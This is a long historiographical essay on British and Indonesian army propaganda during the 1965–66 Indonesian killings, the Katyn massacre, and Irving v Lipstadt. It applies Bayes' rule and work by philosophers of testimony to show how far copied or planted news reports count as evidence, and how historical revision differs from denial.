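Foreign news was the obvious check on the army's version, but Britain was working to influence it. Sukarno's campaign against Malaysia, which the PKI strongly supported, had drawn British troops into fighting on Borneo. The Independent's *How we destroyed Sukarno*, a 1998 extract from a book by Paul Lashmar and James Oliver, reports that the Foreign Office gave its propaganda expert Norman Reddaway £100,000 in cash and told him to do anything he could to get rid of Sukarno. On 5 October 1965 a British political adviser in Singapore recommended doing "what we can surreptitiously to blacken the PKI". The Foreign Office agreed and suggested PKI atrocities and Chinese intervention as themes.

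The Information Research Department, the Foreign Office's propaganda unit, had two methods, and officials called the broad one the bludgeon. According to Inside Indonesia's *The stiletto and the bludgeon*, the department received reports from British missions and passed selected items to news agencies, newspapers and radio stations whose output reached Indonesia. Sukarno had made this easier by keeping foreign correspondents out. Roland Challis, then the BBC's correspondent in Singapore, remembered that "almost the only information you could get was from the British ambassador in Jakarta". An Indonesian who distrusted the army's papers and tuned in to a foreign station might therefore hear the British embassy's preferred account from a broadcaster with a reputation for independence.

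Some of the material was apparently true. British eavesdroppers found that Sukarno was privately communicating every day with the PKI leader, D. N. Aidit, while publicly demanding his capture. The Independent's extract describes Sukarno's dealings with the PKI as Britain's trump card. A historian who dismissed everything the British circulated would miss accurate information about Sukarno.

The second method, the stiletto, was *Kenjataan2*, a newsletter in Indonesian. The title means "Facts", and the 2 is an old way of writing a doubled word. Around ten people under Edward Wynne produced it in a safe house in Singapore and presented it as the work of Indonesian patriots. Its invented regular writers included two students, a sage called Pak Pandir and a young poet. Deception in High Places describes the precautions. An exiled professor of languages translated the text, and the staff kept a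 card index of new Indonesian expressions. They made the layout untidy to look amateurish. Fourteen stations of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service across Asia posted copies to as many as 1,500 influential people, using local stamps and typewriters. This was black propaganda as the British officials defined it, because they meant to leave no trace of its Western origin.

On 8 October London ordered a special issue on the theme that the opportunity must not be wasted. Wynne expected it to circulate in Indonesia in the week of 18 October, just as the para-commandos were reaching Central Java. Its editor did "not cry out for violence", but demanded "that this Communist cancer be cut out of the body of the State". By late November the newsletter was correctly reporting massacres of men, women and children throughout the land, but it blamed the killings on the communists, who were the victims.

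In early January 1966, the newsletter ran the Gerwani story under the title "Subandrio and the Sadists" (Subandrio was Sukarno's foreign minister). It repeated a confession attributed to a fifteen-year-old, Mrs. Djamilah, who had supposedly joined a hundred Gerwani women in cutting a general with razor blades. The newsletter cited the *Jakarta Daily Mail* but did not mention that the army ran that newspaper. The claim had gone from an interrogation room to an army newspaper, then to a British office in Singapore, and back to Indonesia in envelopes with foreign stamps. Because the newsletter repeated the newspaper's claim, it gave readers no additional evidence.

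Gilby documents another such loop by comparing texts. In late October 1965 the Indonesian army compiled a dossier accusing Subandrio of involvement in the Movement. Reddaway obtained copies of such dossiers, sent one to a colleague in Hong Kong to pass to a journalist, and was disappointed by the publicity. Wynne used the material in the newsletter of mid to late December. The dossier and the newsletter give the same dates, meetings and remarks in the same order. In the army's version, Subandrio received a message at 10 a.m. on 1 October asking for instructions. The newsletter added that the message came from the Movement's leader in Jakarta, who was waiting for orders from "his leader – Subandrio!!"

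The effect of this propaganda is uncertain. Wynne wrote in his annual report that anti-communist Indonesians were repeating much of what the newsletter printed. But he was judging his own work, and because the newsletter copied the army, those Indonesians may have got the same claims from the army instead. In November 1965 the Foreign Office estimated that British propaganda "may have contributed marginally" to keeping the generals going. The historian David Easter concludes that Britain at least implicitly encouraged mass murder, but that its effect on Indonesian opinion is hard to assess. He adds that the generals did not appear to need much encouragement.

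A senior official wrote in December 1964 that Britain should help induce the PKI to "show their hand prematurely", so that the army would retaliate. But Inside Indonesia finds no evidence that the British were involved in the events of 1 October 1965. The ambassador, Andrew Gilchrist, later proposed recordings in which the ghosts of the murdered generals would denounce Sukarno and call for vengeance. Aspects of History's *The Voice from the Well* reports that the idea alarmed the professional propagandists in London.

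### The killings in American and British papers

American readers could learn the scale of the killings in 1966 from *Time*, which estimated that more people had died in them than the United States had lost in all its wars of the century. *Time* also called the army's rise and the PKI's destruction "the West's best news for years in Asia", and the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "A Gleam of Light in Asia". *Time* used the word "amok" to explain the killings, as if Indonesians had erupted in rage after a communist coup. Robinson shows that army officers who were organizing the massacres spread this picture of spontaneous popular violence. Western journalists may have got it from them, though the cliché of Asians running amok was much older.

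A year after the events, Britain's *Guardian* still referred to "a communist attempted coup". Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 67617* (2014) lists a letter of 28 October 1966 in which the activist Ralph Schoenman objected that this account was unverified. His objection was fair, but he also had "no doubt" that the PKI had played no part at all, which he couldn't have known either.

In early 1966 scholars at Cornell University circulated a confidential analysis that treated the Movement as an internal army affair rather than a communist coup, and the *Washington Post* reported on the research on 5 March. A reader searching that year's newspapers can therefore find doubts that the coup was communist, but far more articles that assume it was.

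### The army's version becomes schoolbook history

Soon after the murders, the Indonesian military commissioned a team of historians to write a book naming the PKI as the mastermind. A second book was a response to the Cornell analysis. The Conversation's *Ben Anderson’s works on Indonesia challenged Suharto’s military rule* recounts how Guy Pauker, of the American think tank RAND, told an Indonesian general about the Cornell paper. The general sent Nugroho Notosusanto, a military historian, and Ismail Saleh to the United States, where they wrote a reply with Pauker's help. The book came out in English in 1968, but the Cornell paper was not published until 1971.

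Notosusanto later became Suharto's education minister. Pupils learned his account, in which the army had saved the nation from communist traitors, and the government made them watch a film about the events every year. At Lubang Buaya, the government built a museum and a monument with a relief of dancing women beside the well. The museum displays the dead generals' uniforms, which have bloodstains from the gunshot wounds but no damage where the castrations would have been.

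The autopsy reports became public through the government's own carelessness. In 1967 the Cornell scholar George Kahin asked Indonesian officials for documents on the Movement, and in 1976 Jakarta delivered several kilograms of trial records to the university's library. Anderson, who co-wrote the Cornell paper, found the reports in an appendix to the file of an air force officer, Heru Atmojo. He published them in the journal *Indonesia* in April 1987. Suharto's government had banned Anderson from the country years before and could easily call him hostile, but it couldn't plausibly say the same of reports that doctors had written for Suharto within days of the murders and that his own courts had kept.

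The correction spread slowly. In December 1998, seven months after Suharto's fall, Wieringa told a national women's congress in Yogyakarta about the autopsies. Many of the women's activists there were shocked because they had believed the old story. Some asked for proof, which she later sent. The delegates of one large Muslim women's organization walked out because Wieringa and a former Gerwani leader were present. In 2007 the attorney general had new schoolbooks burnt because they questioned the army's version. Wieringa found in 2009 that schoolbooks still echoed Notosusanto. The Jakarta Post's *Propaganda and the genocide the national wound weeps still* (2019) called the tale "too deeply buried in the nation's psyche to be exhumed by facts".

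### Who organized the massacres and who planned the kidnappings

The mutilation story is false, and no serious historian defends it. The army's other central claim, that angry citizens rose up against the communists on their own, is almost as discredited. Robinson's best evidence against it is the timing. The killings began at different times depending on the attitudes of local commanders and the troops available to them. If old hatreds over land and religion had been the cause, the killings should have begun soonest where those hatreds were deepest. Bali was bitterly divided, but almost nobody was killed there for two months, while the island's leftist governor and pro-Sukarno commander held the killings back. After both men lost their influence, about 80,000 people were killed in a little over three months. In West Java, General Ibrahim Adjie hated communism but preferred mass arrests,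 and relatively few people were killed.

Other evidence supports this. Sarwo Edhie told a journalist that his men gave civilians "two or three days' training, then sent them out to kill communists". Former militiamen described army lists of victims and the formal permission they needed before killing anyone. The army's records support these accounts, which is important because killers have an obvious motive to say that they were following orders. Melvin found documents from Aceh showing that commanders armed civil defense units there specifically to help "exterminate" the Movement.

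Robinson accepts that many civilians joined in willingly and that religious and political leaders urged them on. He once held that the mass killing in Bali began only after the para-commandos landed in December, but corrected this after two other historians produced evidence of some killings in the days just before. It is still well established that the army directed the massacres as a whole.

Scholars still disagree about what the PKI's leaders knew of the kidnappings. Anderson and McVey (1971), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the October 1, 1965, Coup in Indonesia*, traced the Movement to a rift within the army. *Still Uninvestigated After 50 Years* goes further, calling the statements of the Movement's leader and of Suharto "mutually supporting lies" and Suharto the plot's beneficiary. Inside Indonesia's *Denial of the Indonesian genocide* cites Melvin's finding that Suharto called the Movement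 a failed communist coup before anyone knew what had happened to the generals. This suggests that he was ready to blame the PKI, but it doesn't show that he was behind the plot.

John Roosa's *Pretext for Mass Murder* (2006) gives the account that many historians now find most convincing. Roosa used court records, declassified CIA papers and interviews, and concluded that Aidit was deeply involved through a secret bureau that dealt with sympathetic officers, while keeping most of the party's leadership in the dark. This fits reasonably well with a Chinese record from August 1965, in which Aidit told Mao Zedong that the PKI planned to set up a military committee. It would be mostly left-wing but include some moderates, so that right-wing commanders would not oppose it at once. Aidit did not mention kidnapping anyone.

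If Roosa is right, the army's accusation was partly true of Aidit and a few associates, but false of the millions of party members and followers whom the army also held responsible. Aidit's testimony in court might have settled the matter, but the army caught him in Central Java in November 1965 and shot him without a trial.

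## How much a copied or planted report counts as evidence

An Indonesian who read two army newspapers in October 1965 and listened to the radio could have come across the story of the mutilated generals three times. All three reports came from the army, so anyone who knew who controlled the press had no more reason to believe the story after the third report than after the first. The strength of the first report as evidence depends on how likely the army was to spread the story if it was false. Probability theory makes both judgments more exact.

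### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H stand for the hypothesis that an event happened, and ¬H for the hypothesis that it did not. E is the evidence, in this case the appearance of a report. P(H) is the probability that a reader gives to H before seeing the report, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability that the report would appear if the event had happened, and P(E | ¬H) is the probability that it would appear if the event had not happened. Bayes' rule connects them:

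P(H | E) / P(¬H | E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

The left side gives the odds of the event given the report, and P(H) / P(¬H) gives the odds without it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the report changes the odds. A ratio above 1 raises them, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose that a report would appear with probability 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it did not. The ratio is 4. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent, ends up with odds of 4 to 10, or about 29 percent. (The figures are only illustrations. Nobody has measured them for the newspapers of the 1950s.)

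If ten reporters investigate separately and all report the event, their ratios multiply. Ten fours multiplied together make 1,048,576, so odds of 1 to 10 become about 100,000 to 1. "Separately" here means that the reports are conditionally independent. If the event happened, one reporter's story must not make another's any more or less likely, and the same must hold if the event did not happen.

But suppose ten newspapers print the same wire story, and each would have printed it whether it was true or false. Then the only evidence is that the agency sent the story. The ratio is still 4, and the reader who has seen all ten should stay at 29 percent.

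### How often newspapers printed the same story

Copying was normal in American newspapers. In *Newswire*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 138 million articles from the front pages of local papers published between 1878 and 1977. They trained a program to group articles that came from the same dispatch, even when editors had shortened them. They found 2,719,607 distinct wire stories, which the papers had printed about 32.1 million times, an average of nearly twelve times each. Suppose one report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. A reader who took twelve printings of it for twelve independent reports would multiply the odds by nearly 17 million instead. The papers printed stories that mentioned Dwight Eisenhower, the person who appears most often in the collection, an average of 33.7 times.

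The average of twelve covers only stories that spread. The researchers left out anything that appeared three times or fewer, because most of those cases were duplicate scans of one newspaper. But they also counted only the front pages of preserved and scanned papers. *Southern Newswires* (McRae, 2025) searched whole newspapers from the American South between 1960 and 1975 and found 9,571,254 printings of 1,768,567 dispatches, an average of between five and six each. A lower average is to be expected for a single region and without the cut-off.

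Grouping articles by their wording finds copies of a dispatch, but not separate dispatches that share a source. Silcock and colleagues trained their program to keep Associated Press and United Press stories about the same event apart, however similar they looked. That is right for counting dispatches. But if both agencies' correspondents got their news of the Guatemalan invasion from the rebels' spokesman in Honduras, the program would count two stories where a historian should count one source. Discovering this requires finding out whom the correspondents talked to.

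The newspapers sometimes help. McRae's collection keeps each paper's version of a dispatch, so a researcher could look for editors who cut the words "rebel headquarters said" and printed the rest.

### Stories that a government may have planted

So far the agency has been honest and a false report has been a mistake. Now let q be the probability that a government planted the story, as the reader judges it before seeing the report. Assume that a planted story would appear with probability 0.9 whether or not the event happened. With probability 1 − q nobody planted anything, and the earlier figures of 0.8 and 0.2 apply. Adding up the ways in which the report could appear gives the new ratio:

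[0.9q + 0.8(1 − q)] / [0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)]

If q is 0.5, this comes to 0.85 divided by 0.55, or about 1.5. If q is 1, it is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or exactly 1.

Suspicion weakens the evidence much more when one government could have planted every report. Suppose there is a probability q that a government runs all ten newspapers, in which case each prints the story with probability 0.9, whether or not the story is true. Otherwise, the newspapers are honest and investigate separately. The table compares one report with ten.

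| Chance of planting (q) | Ratio for one report | Ratio for ten reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A suspicion of 1 percent hardly matters for one report, but it lowers the value of ten from a million to 31. At a suspicion of 50 percent (q = 0.5), ten reports are worth slightly less than one, because honest newspapers often miss things. On these figures, ten honest newspapers would all report a true event only about 11 percent of the time, while a government that ran all ten would get complete agreement about 35 percent of the time. Complete agreement is therefore partly a sign of control, and in Jakarta under army control it was very weak evidence.

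When q reaches 1, the reader who started at 9 percent goes back to 9 percent, not to zero. Learning that a government planted a story removes the support the story seemed to give but does not show that the event never happened.

This result assumes the government was equally likely to plant the story whether it was true or false. Governments often prefer true stories because they are harder to discredit. If a government would plant a story with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, a story known to be planted still has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of being true.

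A government that has real evidence has less need to fake it, so a fake can also push the ratio a little below 1. When readers learned that the CIA had planted the arms in Nicaragua, they could reasonably infer that the agency had no real Soviet submarine to show. But anyone who concluded from the fake cache that no arms were coming from the Soviet bloc would have been wrong, because the Alfhem delivered Czechoslovak arms to Guatemala later the same month.

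### Undercutting and rebutting evidence

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Pollock uses the term "undercutting defeater" for evidence that takes away support for a conclusion without proving the opposite. A rebutting defeater, by contrast, is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. In his example, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is a reason not to rely on Herbert's statement, but it gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist could be right by accident.

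In terms of Bayes' rule, an undercutting defeater moves a report's likelihood ratio towards 1. A rebutting defeater is further evidence with its own likelihood ratio below 1.

The Indonesian atrocity story was both undercut and rebutted. The women who confessed to mutilating the generals later said that soldiers had tortured them. Torture undercuts a confession because a prisoner will confess under torture even to things she did not do. The torture alone would have left open whether somebody had mutilated the generals, but the autopsy reports rebutted the claim that anyone had. Similarly, the CIA's involvement in news of the invasion is a reason to stop relying on the Anaheim newspaper's figure of a 5,000-man army, but showing that the figure was false takes records of a force of about 480 men.

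A charge of planting also needs evidence. Pollock points out that a defeater can itself be defeated, and the original argument then regains its force. If Simon turns out to be a liar with a grudge, Herbert's word counts again. Governments often answer an embarrassing report by calling it enemy propaganda. *Time* dismissed Guatemala's exposure of the 1954 plot in roughly this way. The charge was wrong, so the exposure should have kept whatever weight it had.

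It is harder to say how undercutting evidence should affect a belief when the person has forgotten where it came from. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has argued that such evidence undercuts a belief only in combination with a further belief about what the first is based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects that claim. Suppose that a man read about the 5,000-man army in a newspaper and remembers the number but not where he read it. He then learns that the CIA was steering reports about the invasion. If Sturgeon is right, this gives him no reason to revise his belief unless he also thinks that the number came from such a report. Whichever philosopher is right, the man will probably not make the connection, and a language model that has kept the number without the source is in much the same position.

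### Goldman's argument that copied agreement adds nothing

The most influential argument about dependent opinions comes from *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), which asks how a layperson should choose between specialists who disagree. Goldman argues that siding with the majority can be a mistake. If a guru has a thousand disciples who believe whatever he believes, their agreement makes his opinion no more credible than it was when he held it alone.

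The formal argument concerns two people, X and Y, who both believe H. X(H) stands for the fact that X believes H, and Y(H) for the fact that Y does.

1. A novice who learns that X believes H should multiply the odds on H by P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | ¬H).
2. If the novice then learns that Y also believes H, the odds should change by the further factor P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) & ¬H).
3. If Y believes everything that X believes, both probabilities in this further factor equal 1, so the factor is 1.
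4. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X only some of the time, provided that Y is just as likely to follow when X is wrong as when X is right.
5. So the agreement of such a follower gives the novice no additional reason to believe H.

Goldman calls a person like Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Premise 4 is the important one for newspapers. A local paper that had room for 40 percent of the dispatches it received did not follow United Press slavishly, but if it chose them by length or local interest, its choices did not depend on whether the dispatches were true.

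When one person, Y, agrees with another, X, Y's opinion adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness does, or Y may have heard X's reasons, looked for objections and found that the reasons held up. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and independent people can outweigh a larger group, so creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

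A novice often can't tell how independent a group's members are from one another. Goldman reports Pollock's suggestion that, without evidence to the contrary, people may presume independence and go by how many members agree. This may be reasonable for a group of strangers, but it fails for American newspapers, since nearly everyone who has studied them knows how much they took from news agencies.

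### Coady's reply and its limits

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster. Several sensible people in Porto Alegre believe a forecaster who predicts a cold day. None of them knows meteorology, and all would have believed whatever she predicted, but they trust her because they know her record. Somebody who has never heard of her learns from their trust that she is probably good at her job, and so has more reason to expect a cold day. Coady calls the ability to recognize experts meta-expertise.

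He is right about the forecaster, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer if we allow for doubt about the source. Suppose a news agency is equally likely to be good or useless. A good agency sends the report with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, while a useless one sends it with probability 0.5 either way. The report alone is then about 1.9 times as likely to be sent if it is true as if it is false. Suppose also that an editor prints 90 percent of a good agency's stories and 30 percent of a useless agency's, without checking any of them. If the editor prints the report, the ratio rises to about 2.6, because the agency is now more likely to be a good one.

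But the ratio cannot rise above 4, however many such editors print the report, and ten bring it close to that limit. They can convince a reader that the agency is good, but they cannot make the report stronger evidence than one from an agency already known to be good. Most readers in 1954 already trusted United Press, so the papers that subscribed to it added almost no evidence by printing its reports. A planted story can mislead readers even when they are right to trust the agency, because it deceives the agency itself.

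Coady has extended his defense to rumors. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds his argument about majorities of experts persuasive but rejects this extension. Coady argues that people usually pass on only what they find plausible, so a widespread rumor has survived many people's judgment. Alexandra replies that false stories also seem plausible to people who share false beliefs that support them, as when medieval Christians spread the story that Jews murdered children for their blood. He grants that workplace rumors tend to be accurate, because colleagues care about the answer, can find people who know, and remember who misled them. None of those safeguards existed in Java in late 1965. A villager who had heard for weeks that communists were savages would have found the razor blade story easy to believe, so its popularity mostly reflected how well the earlier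 propaganda had worked.

### Lackey's dilemma and Barnett's answer

Jennifer Lackey made a different argument against the principle in 2013. She asked what kind of dependence could make an opinion worthless when the two people are equally competent. She argued that if the follower thought critically about the source before relying on it, his agreement adds support. If he merely parroted the source, he was being irrational and so was not an equal in the first place. She concluded that neither case requires a special principle about dependence.

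In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They all say that a certain chicken is male. They are rational, equally competent and perhaps unaware of one another, yet their agreement is worth no more than one person's opinion, because anyone who knew they shared a method could have predicted the other opinions from the first. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds no evidence if one could have been certain of it in advance, given the opinions already counted.

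This account fits the press better than Lackey's, because reporters who have never met can depend on the same source. If ten correspondents each telephone the same rebel headquarters, none of them is copying another, but their matching reports should still count as only one.

Barnett also considers followers who check their source's reputation but not its answer. If a student checks a classmate's record, decides she is reliable and then copies her answer, the useful information is his good opinion of her, and the copying adds nothing to it. Similarly, a newspaper's subscription to United Press is some evidence that an editor thought well of the agency. A reader can count that evidence once, but not again for every dispatch the paper prints.

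Differences between copies can also mislead. Barnett imagines a student who rolls a die and copies his classmate's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers sometimes differ from hers, but they add no information about the question. Similarly, when one newspaper prints three paragraphs of a dispatch and another prints seven, a reader may take them for separate reports. If the editors cut for length, the differences provide no further evidence about the events reported.

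### Editors who check before printing

Some editors did check stories before reprinting them, and in those cases a reprint adds some evidence. Suppose an editor makes inquiries and prints a true story with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.6. Her decision to print has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which multiplied by the dispatch's ratio of 4 gives 6. If three such editors inquired separately and all printed the story, the total would be 13.5, far more than 4 but far less than the 256 that four independent reports would give.

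Under the same figures, a refusal to print counts heavily against a report. An editor's decision not to print after checking has a ratio of 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25, which more than cancels three printings. Archives preserve what newspapers printed but rarely record what they turned down. Anyone who counts only the printings will therefore overestimate the support for a report, unless editors dropped stories mainly for lack of space.

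Checking a story also adds no evidence if the people who planted it control the answer. If the CIA had sent Jules Dubois, a careful reporter, a faked negative of the submarine photograph and he had accepted it, his word would have given readers no better reason to believe the story.

In circular reporting, other outlets repeat a source's claim, and it comes back looking like confirmation. Norman Reddaway tried to start such a loop when he sent an Indonesian army dossier to Hong Kong. A foreign newspaper article based on the dossier would have looked to an Indonesian reader like an outside investigation, but it would have added no further evidence (a further ratio of 1). A government can even mislead its own members this way. After the Kersten committee of the US House repeated the submarine story, a later reader could find it in both a newspaper and a congressional report, although both were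 repeating something the CIA had invented.

### Katyn, where the Nazi accusation was true

In April 1943 German radio announced that mass graves of Polish officers had been found in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk, and accused the Soviet secret police of shooting them in the spring of 1940. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, exploited the discovery to try to divide the Allies. The Soviet government answered that the Germans had shot the Poles in 1941, after they invaded. Once the Red Army retook Smolensk, a Soviet commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko investigated and, in January 1944, blamed the Germans.

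The Nazi accusation was true, contrary to the official inquiry's finding. The Soviet government admitted responsibility in 1990, and in 1992 Russia released the decision of 5 March 1940 in which Stalin and his colleagues approved the killings. The secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners at several places, about 4,400 of them at Katyn.

A reader in 1943 could fairly have given Goebbels's word a likelihood ratio of about 1, since Goebbels would have accused the Soviets whether or not they were guilty. The same goes for the Burdenko report. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the Soviets were innocent because the Nazis called them guilty. This mistake is over-correction, which means rejecting a true claim because propagandists also made it. It treats a ratio of about 1 as though it were close to 0.

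Neither government's word settled anything, so a careful reader needed evidence that neither had produced. The prisoners' families had stopped receiving letters in the spring of 1940. If the men had stayed alive in Soviet camps until the Germans captured them in the summer of 1941, the letters should have continued for another year. The silence was much more likely if the Soviets had killed them. Polish officials had also been asking Moscow about the missing officers since 1941, well before the Germans announced anything, and had received evasive answers. This evidence persuaded Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, who told London in May 1943 that the Soviets were probably guilty, in a report the British government kept secret.

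Reports from experts and visitors are harder to weigh. Germany brought in a commission of forensic doctors from a dozen countries, nearly all of them occupied by Germany or allied with it. The doctors examined bodies themselves and dated the deaths to the spring of 1940. They were not just repeating Goebbels, but most of them could not safely have disagreed. François Naville's signature counts for more than the others because he came from neutral Switzerland and stood by his findings after the war. Two other members withdrew their findings when communists held power in their countries. Their signatures and their withdrawals both count for less because they were under pressure each time.

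The Soviets took Western correspondents to the graves at Katyn in January 1944. Kathleen Harriman, the American ambassador's daughter, went with them and reported that the Germans were probably responsible. She was a sincere foreign witness, but her hosts had prepared the site and chosen what she saw, so one could have predicted the group's findings before the trip.

The main German accusation was true, but the German account was not reliable in detail. German announcements claimed that the forest held more than 10,000 bodies, over twice the real number. Goebbels also wanted to hide the discovery of German-made ammunition in the graves. German firms had exported such ammunition before the war, so its presence did little to incriminate Germany, but he feared that it would ruin the story. A reader therefore has to judge the accusation, the number of dead and the omission of the ammunition separately.

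Some claims in the Cold War propaganda about Guatemala and Indonesia were true or probably true. Arbenz did have close ties to communists, and Aidit probably knew about the plot against the generals. The CIA and the Indonesian army would have made these claims even if they were false, but that is not a reason to reject them.

### Declassified files are state documents too

Historians find the Katyn decision convincing even though it comes from a secret police state. The officials who wrote it were recording their own crime for one another, and they would hardly have invented it. Evidence from outside the file also supports it. In 1991 investigators opened graves at Kharkiv and Mednoye and found the remains of prisoners from two other camps, as the documents implied.

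Readers should test statements in a government's secret files the same way they test newspapers it influenced, by asking how much more likely the writer was to make each statement if it was true than if it was false. The telegram about the submarine photograph has a very high likelihood ratio as evidence of the deception. But officers also wrote to impress their superiors. If an officer would report success with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, his report has a ratio of only 1.5. This is a sensible way to read Edward Wynne's claim that Indonesians were repeating his newsletter, or the CIA's assurance to Eisenhower that only one rebel had died.

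Officials copy one another, as newspapers do. A field officer's guess can be repeated in a station's cable, a headquarters summary and a briefing for the president, and seem more authoritative each time. Three documents in a declassified collection may therefore all repeat one officer's guess. As with newspapers, a later document is independent evidence only if its writer had another way of knowing.

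Deletions make it risky to argue from what a file does not contain. Suppose reviewers would remove a certain written order from a release with probability 0.9. A reader who searches the released pages would find nothing 90 percent of the time if the order existed and 100 percent of the time if it did not. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9, so finding nothing hardly counts as evidence against the order's existence. If reviewers would remove it with probability 0.1, the ratio would be 0.1, and finding nothing would be fairly strong evidence against its existence.

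The high figure applies to the State Department's 1983 volume on Guatemala, so the lack of any mention of the CIA there was no evidence that the agency had stayed out. The 2003 supplement is a much better basis for arguing from what a record leaves out, because its cuts are marked. The released papers on the CIA's plans to kill Guatemalan leaders are a poor basis, because the names of the intended victims are missing.

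## Telling historical revision from historical denial

Historical revision and historical denial can both reject an established account and point to new evidence. Benedict Anderson was revising history in April 1987 when he published the autopsy reports that refuted the Indonesian army's atrocity story. The British writer David Irving was engaged in denial the following year when he testified at a trial in Toronto. According to the American historian Deborah Lipstadt, Irving declared there that he now thought the Nazi gas chambers were a myth. He relied on a report by Fred Leuchter, who built execution equipment.

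Historical revision means changing historians' account of the past because of new evidence or better reasoning. Historical denial means rejecting a well-supported account by ignoring, distorting or inventing evidence. A claim's age doesn't show whether it is revision or denial, since a government can also deny the past by keeping an old story that the evidence now contradicts.

### Tucker on revision and revisionism

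In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker describes three legitimate ways to revise history. Historians may find new evidence, as they did when they discovered the archives in the early nineteenth century. They may change their minds about which events were significant. American support for the Afghan resistance of the 1980s, for example, looked different after the attacks of 2001. Or they may judge the same events by different values, as art historians do when they re-evaluate old paintings.

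Tucker reserves the word "revisionist" for accounts that are "immune to the effects of new evidence". Other historians often use the word neutrally, so "denial" is clearer. Tucker thinks such accounts put therapeutic values ahead of cognitive ones. Cognitive values, such as precision, consistency and diligence in searching for evidence, help a historian choose the more probable explanation. Therapeutic values concern the audience's feelings, such as relief from guilt or pride in the nation. Historians can have political loyalties as long as the cognitive values come first. Tomáš Masaryk led the Czech national movement, yet he helped to expose supposedly ancient Czech poems as forgeries.

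A historian can have a bad motive without being a denier. Tucker believes that the German historian Ernst Nolte presented Nazism as a response to Soviet communism in order to lighten German guilt, a motive much like that of Holocaust deniers. But Nolte accepted the evidence that the Holocaust happened. Tucker compares him to a defense attorney who pleads for a lighter sentence after the conviction, and concludes that Nolte's critics can call him a poor historian but not a fabricator.

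Tucker accepts that conspiracies happen, so when an account alleges one, he asks for evidence of the steps linking the supposed plotters' interests to the outcome. In 1991 a Czech writer named Dolejší claimed that the communist secret police had run the dissident movement Charter 77 from the start, and had then made a deal with its leaders to share power. Tucker replies that no document or witness supports this, whereas similar deals in Latin America and South Africa left plenty of evidence. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that evidence would be expected to have surfaced. It would have been a poor answer to Guatemala's charge, in January 1954, of an American plot, because the CIA's files stayed closed for decades.

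A reviewer of Tucker's book *Our Knowledge of the Past* objects that he separates knowledge from interpretation too sharply. Tucker treats the choice of what to include as a matter of significance, on which historians may reasonably differ. But the State Department's 1983 volume on Guatemala misled readers mainly by what its reviewers cut, which shows that an omission can distort the evidence even when its defenders call it a judgment of significance.

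### Four tests for a new account

Tucker's distinction suggests four tests, and recent work on Indonesia in 1965 illustrates all of them. The most obvious is whether an author who overturns an accepted account has evidence that earlier historians lacked, such as the doctors' reports Anderson had, or can point to a mistake in their reasoning.

Independent convergence means that sources with no common origin support the new account. The women who survived Lubang Buaya and the doctors who examined the bodies knew different things and had different reasons to speak, and both groups contradicted the mutilation story.

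How an author treats contrary documents is harder to fake. An honest author tells readers about the evidence that fits their argument worst and tries to explain it. Geoffrey Robinson, who argues that the army directed the killings, discusses the communist newspaper's editorial in support of the September 30th Movement, although it is awkward for his argument. Readers therefore know that the document exists and can disagree with his explanation of it.

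It takes time to see whether a writer is willing to be corrected. Robinson changed his account of when the mass killing in Bali began after two other historians produced evidence against it. Deniers may also change details, so a correction is evidence of this willingness only if it changes a claim that matters to the writer.

Researchers who build benchmarks that pair factual with revisionist accounts also have to distinguish revision from denial. An account can pass one of the tests and fail the others, and David Irving's work is the best-documented example.

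### Irving v Lipstadt

Lipstadt's book *Denying the Holocaust* called Irving one of the most dangerous spokespersons for Holocaust denial and accused him of bending evidence to fit his politics. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin Books, for libel in London, and the trial ran from January to April 2000. The defendants had to prove that what Lipstadt had written was substantially true. The judge, Gray, had to decide how Irving had treated the evidence. He stressed in *Trial Judgement* that it was not his job to decide what had happened in Nazi Germany.

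The defense hired Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany at Cambridge. In his report, *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial* (1999), Evans traced Irving's footnotes back to the documents they cited. The report ran to 750 pages, according to History News Network's *Richard Evans*. For each disputed passage, Evans asked whether the document was genuine, whether it supported the sentence, and what Irving had left out. The transcript published by Holocaust Denial on Trial shows that he concentrated on a "chain of documents" that Irving himself had offered as proof that Hitler was comparatively well disposed to the Jews. This was a good choice because Irving could hardly complain that the sources were unsuitable.

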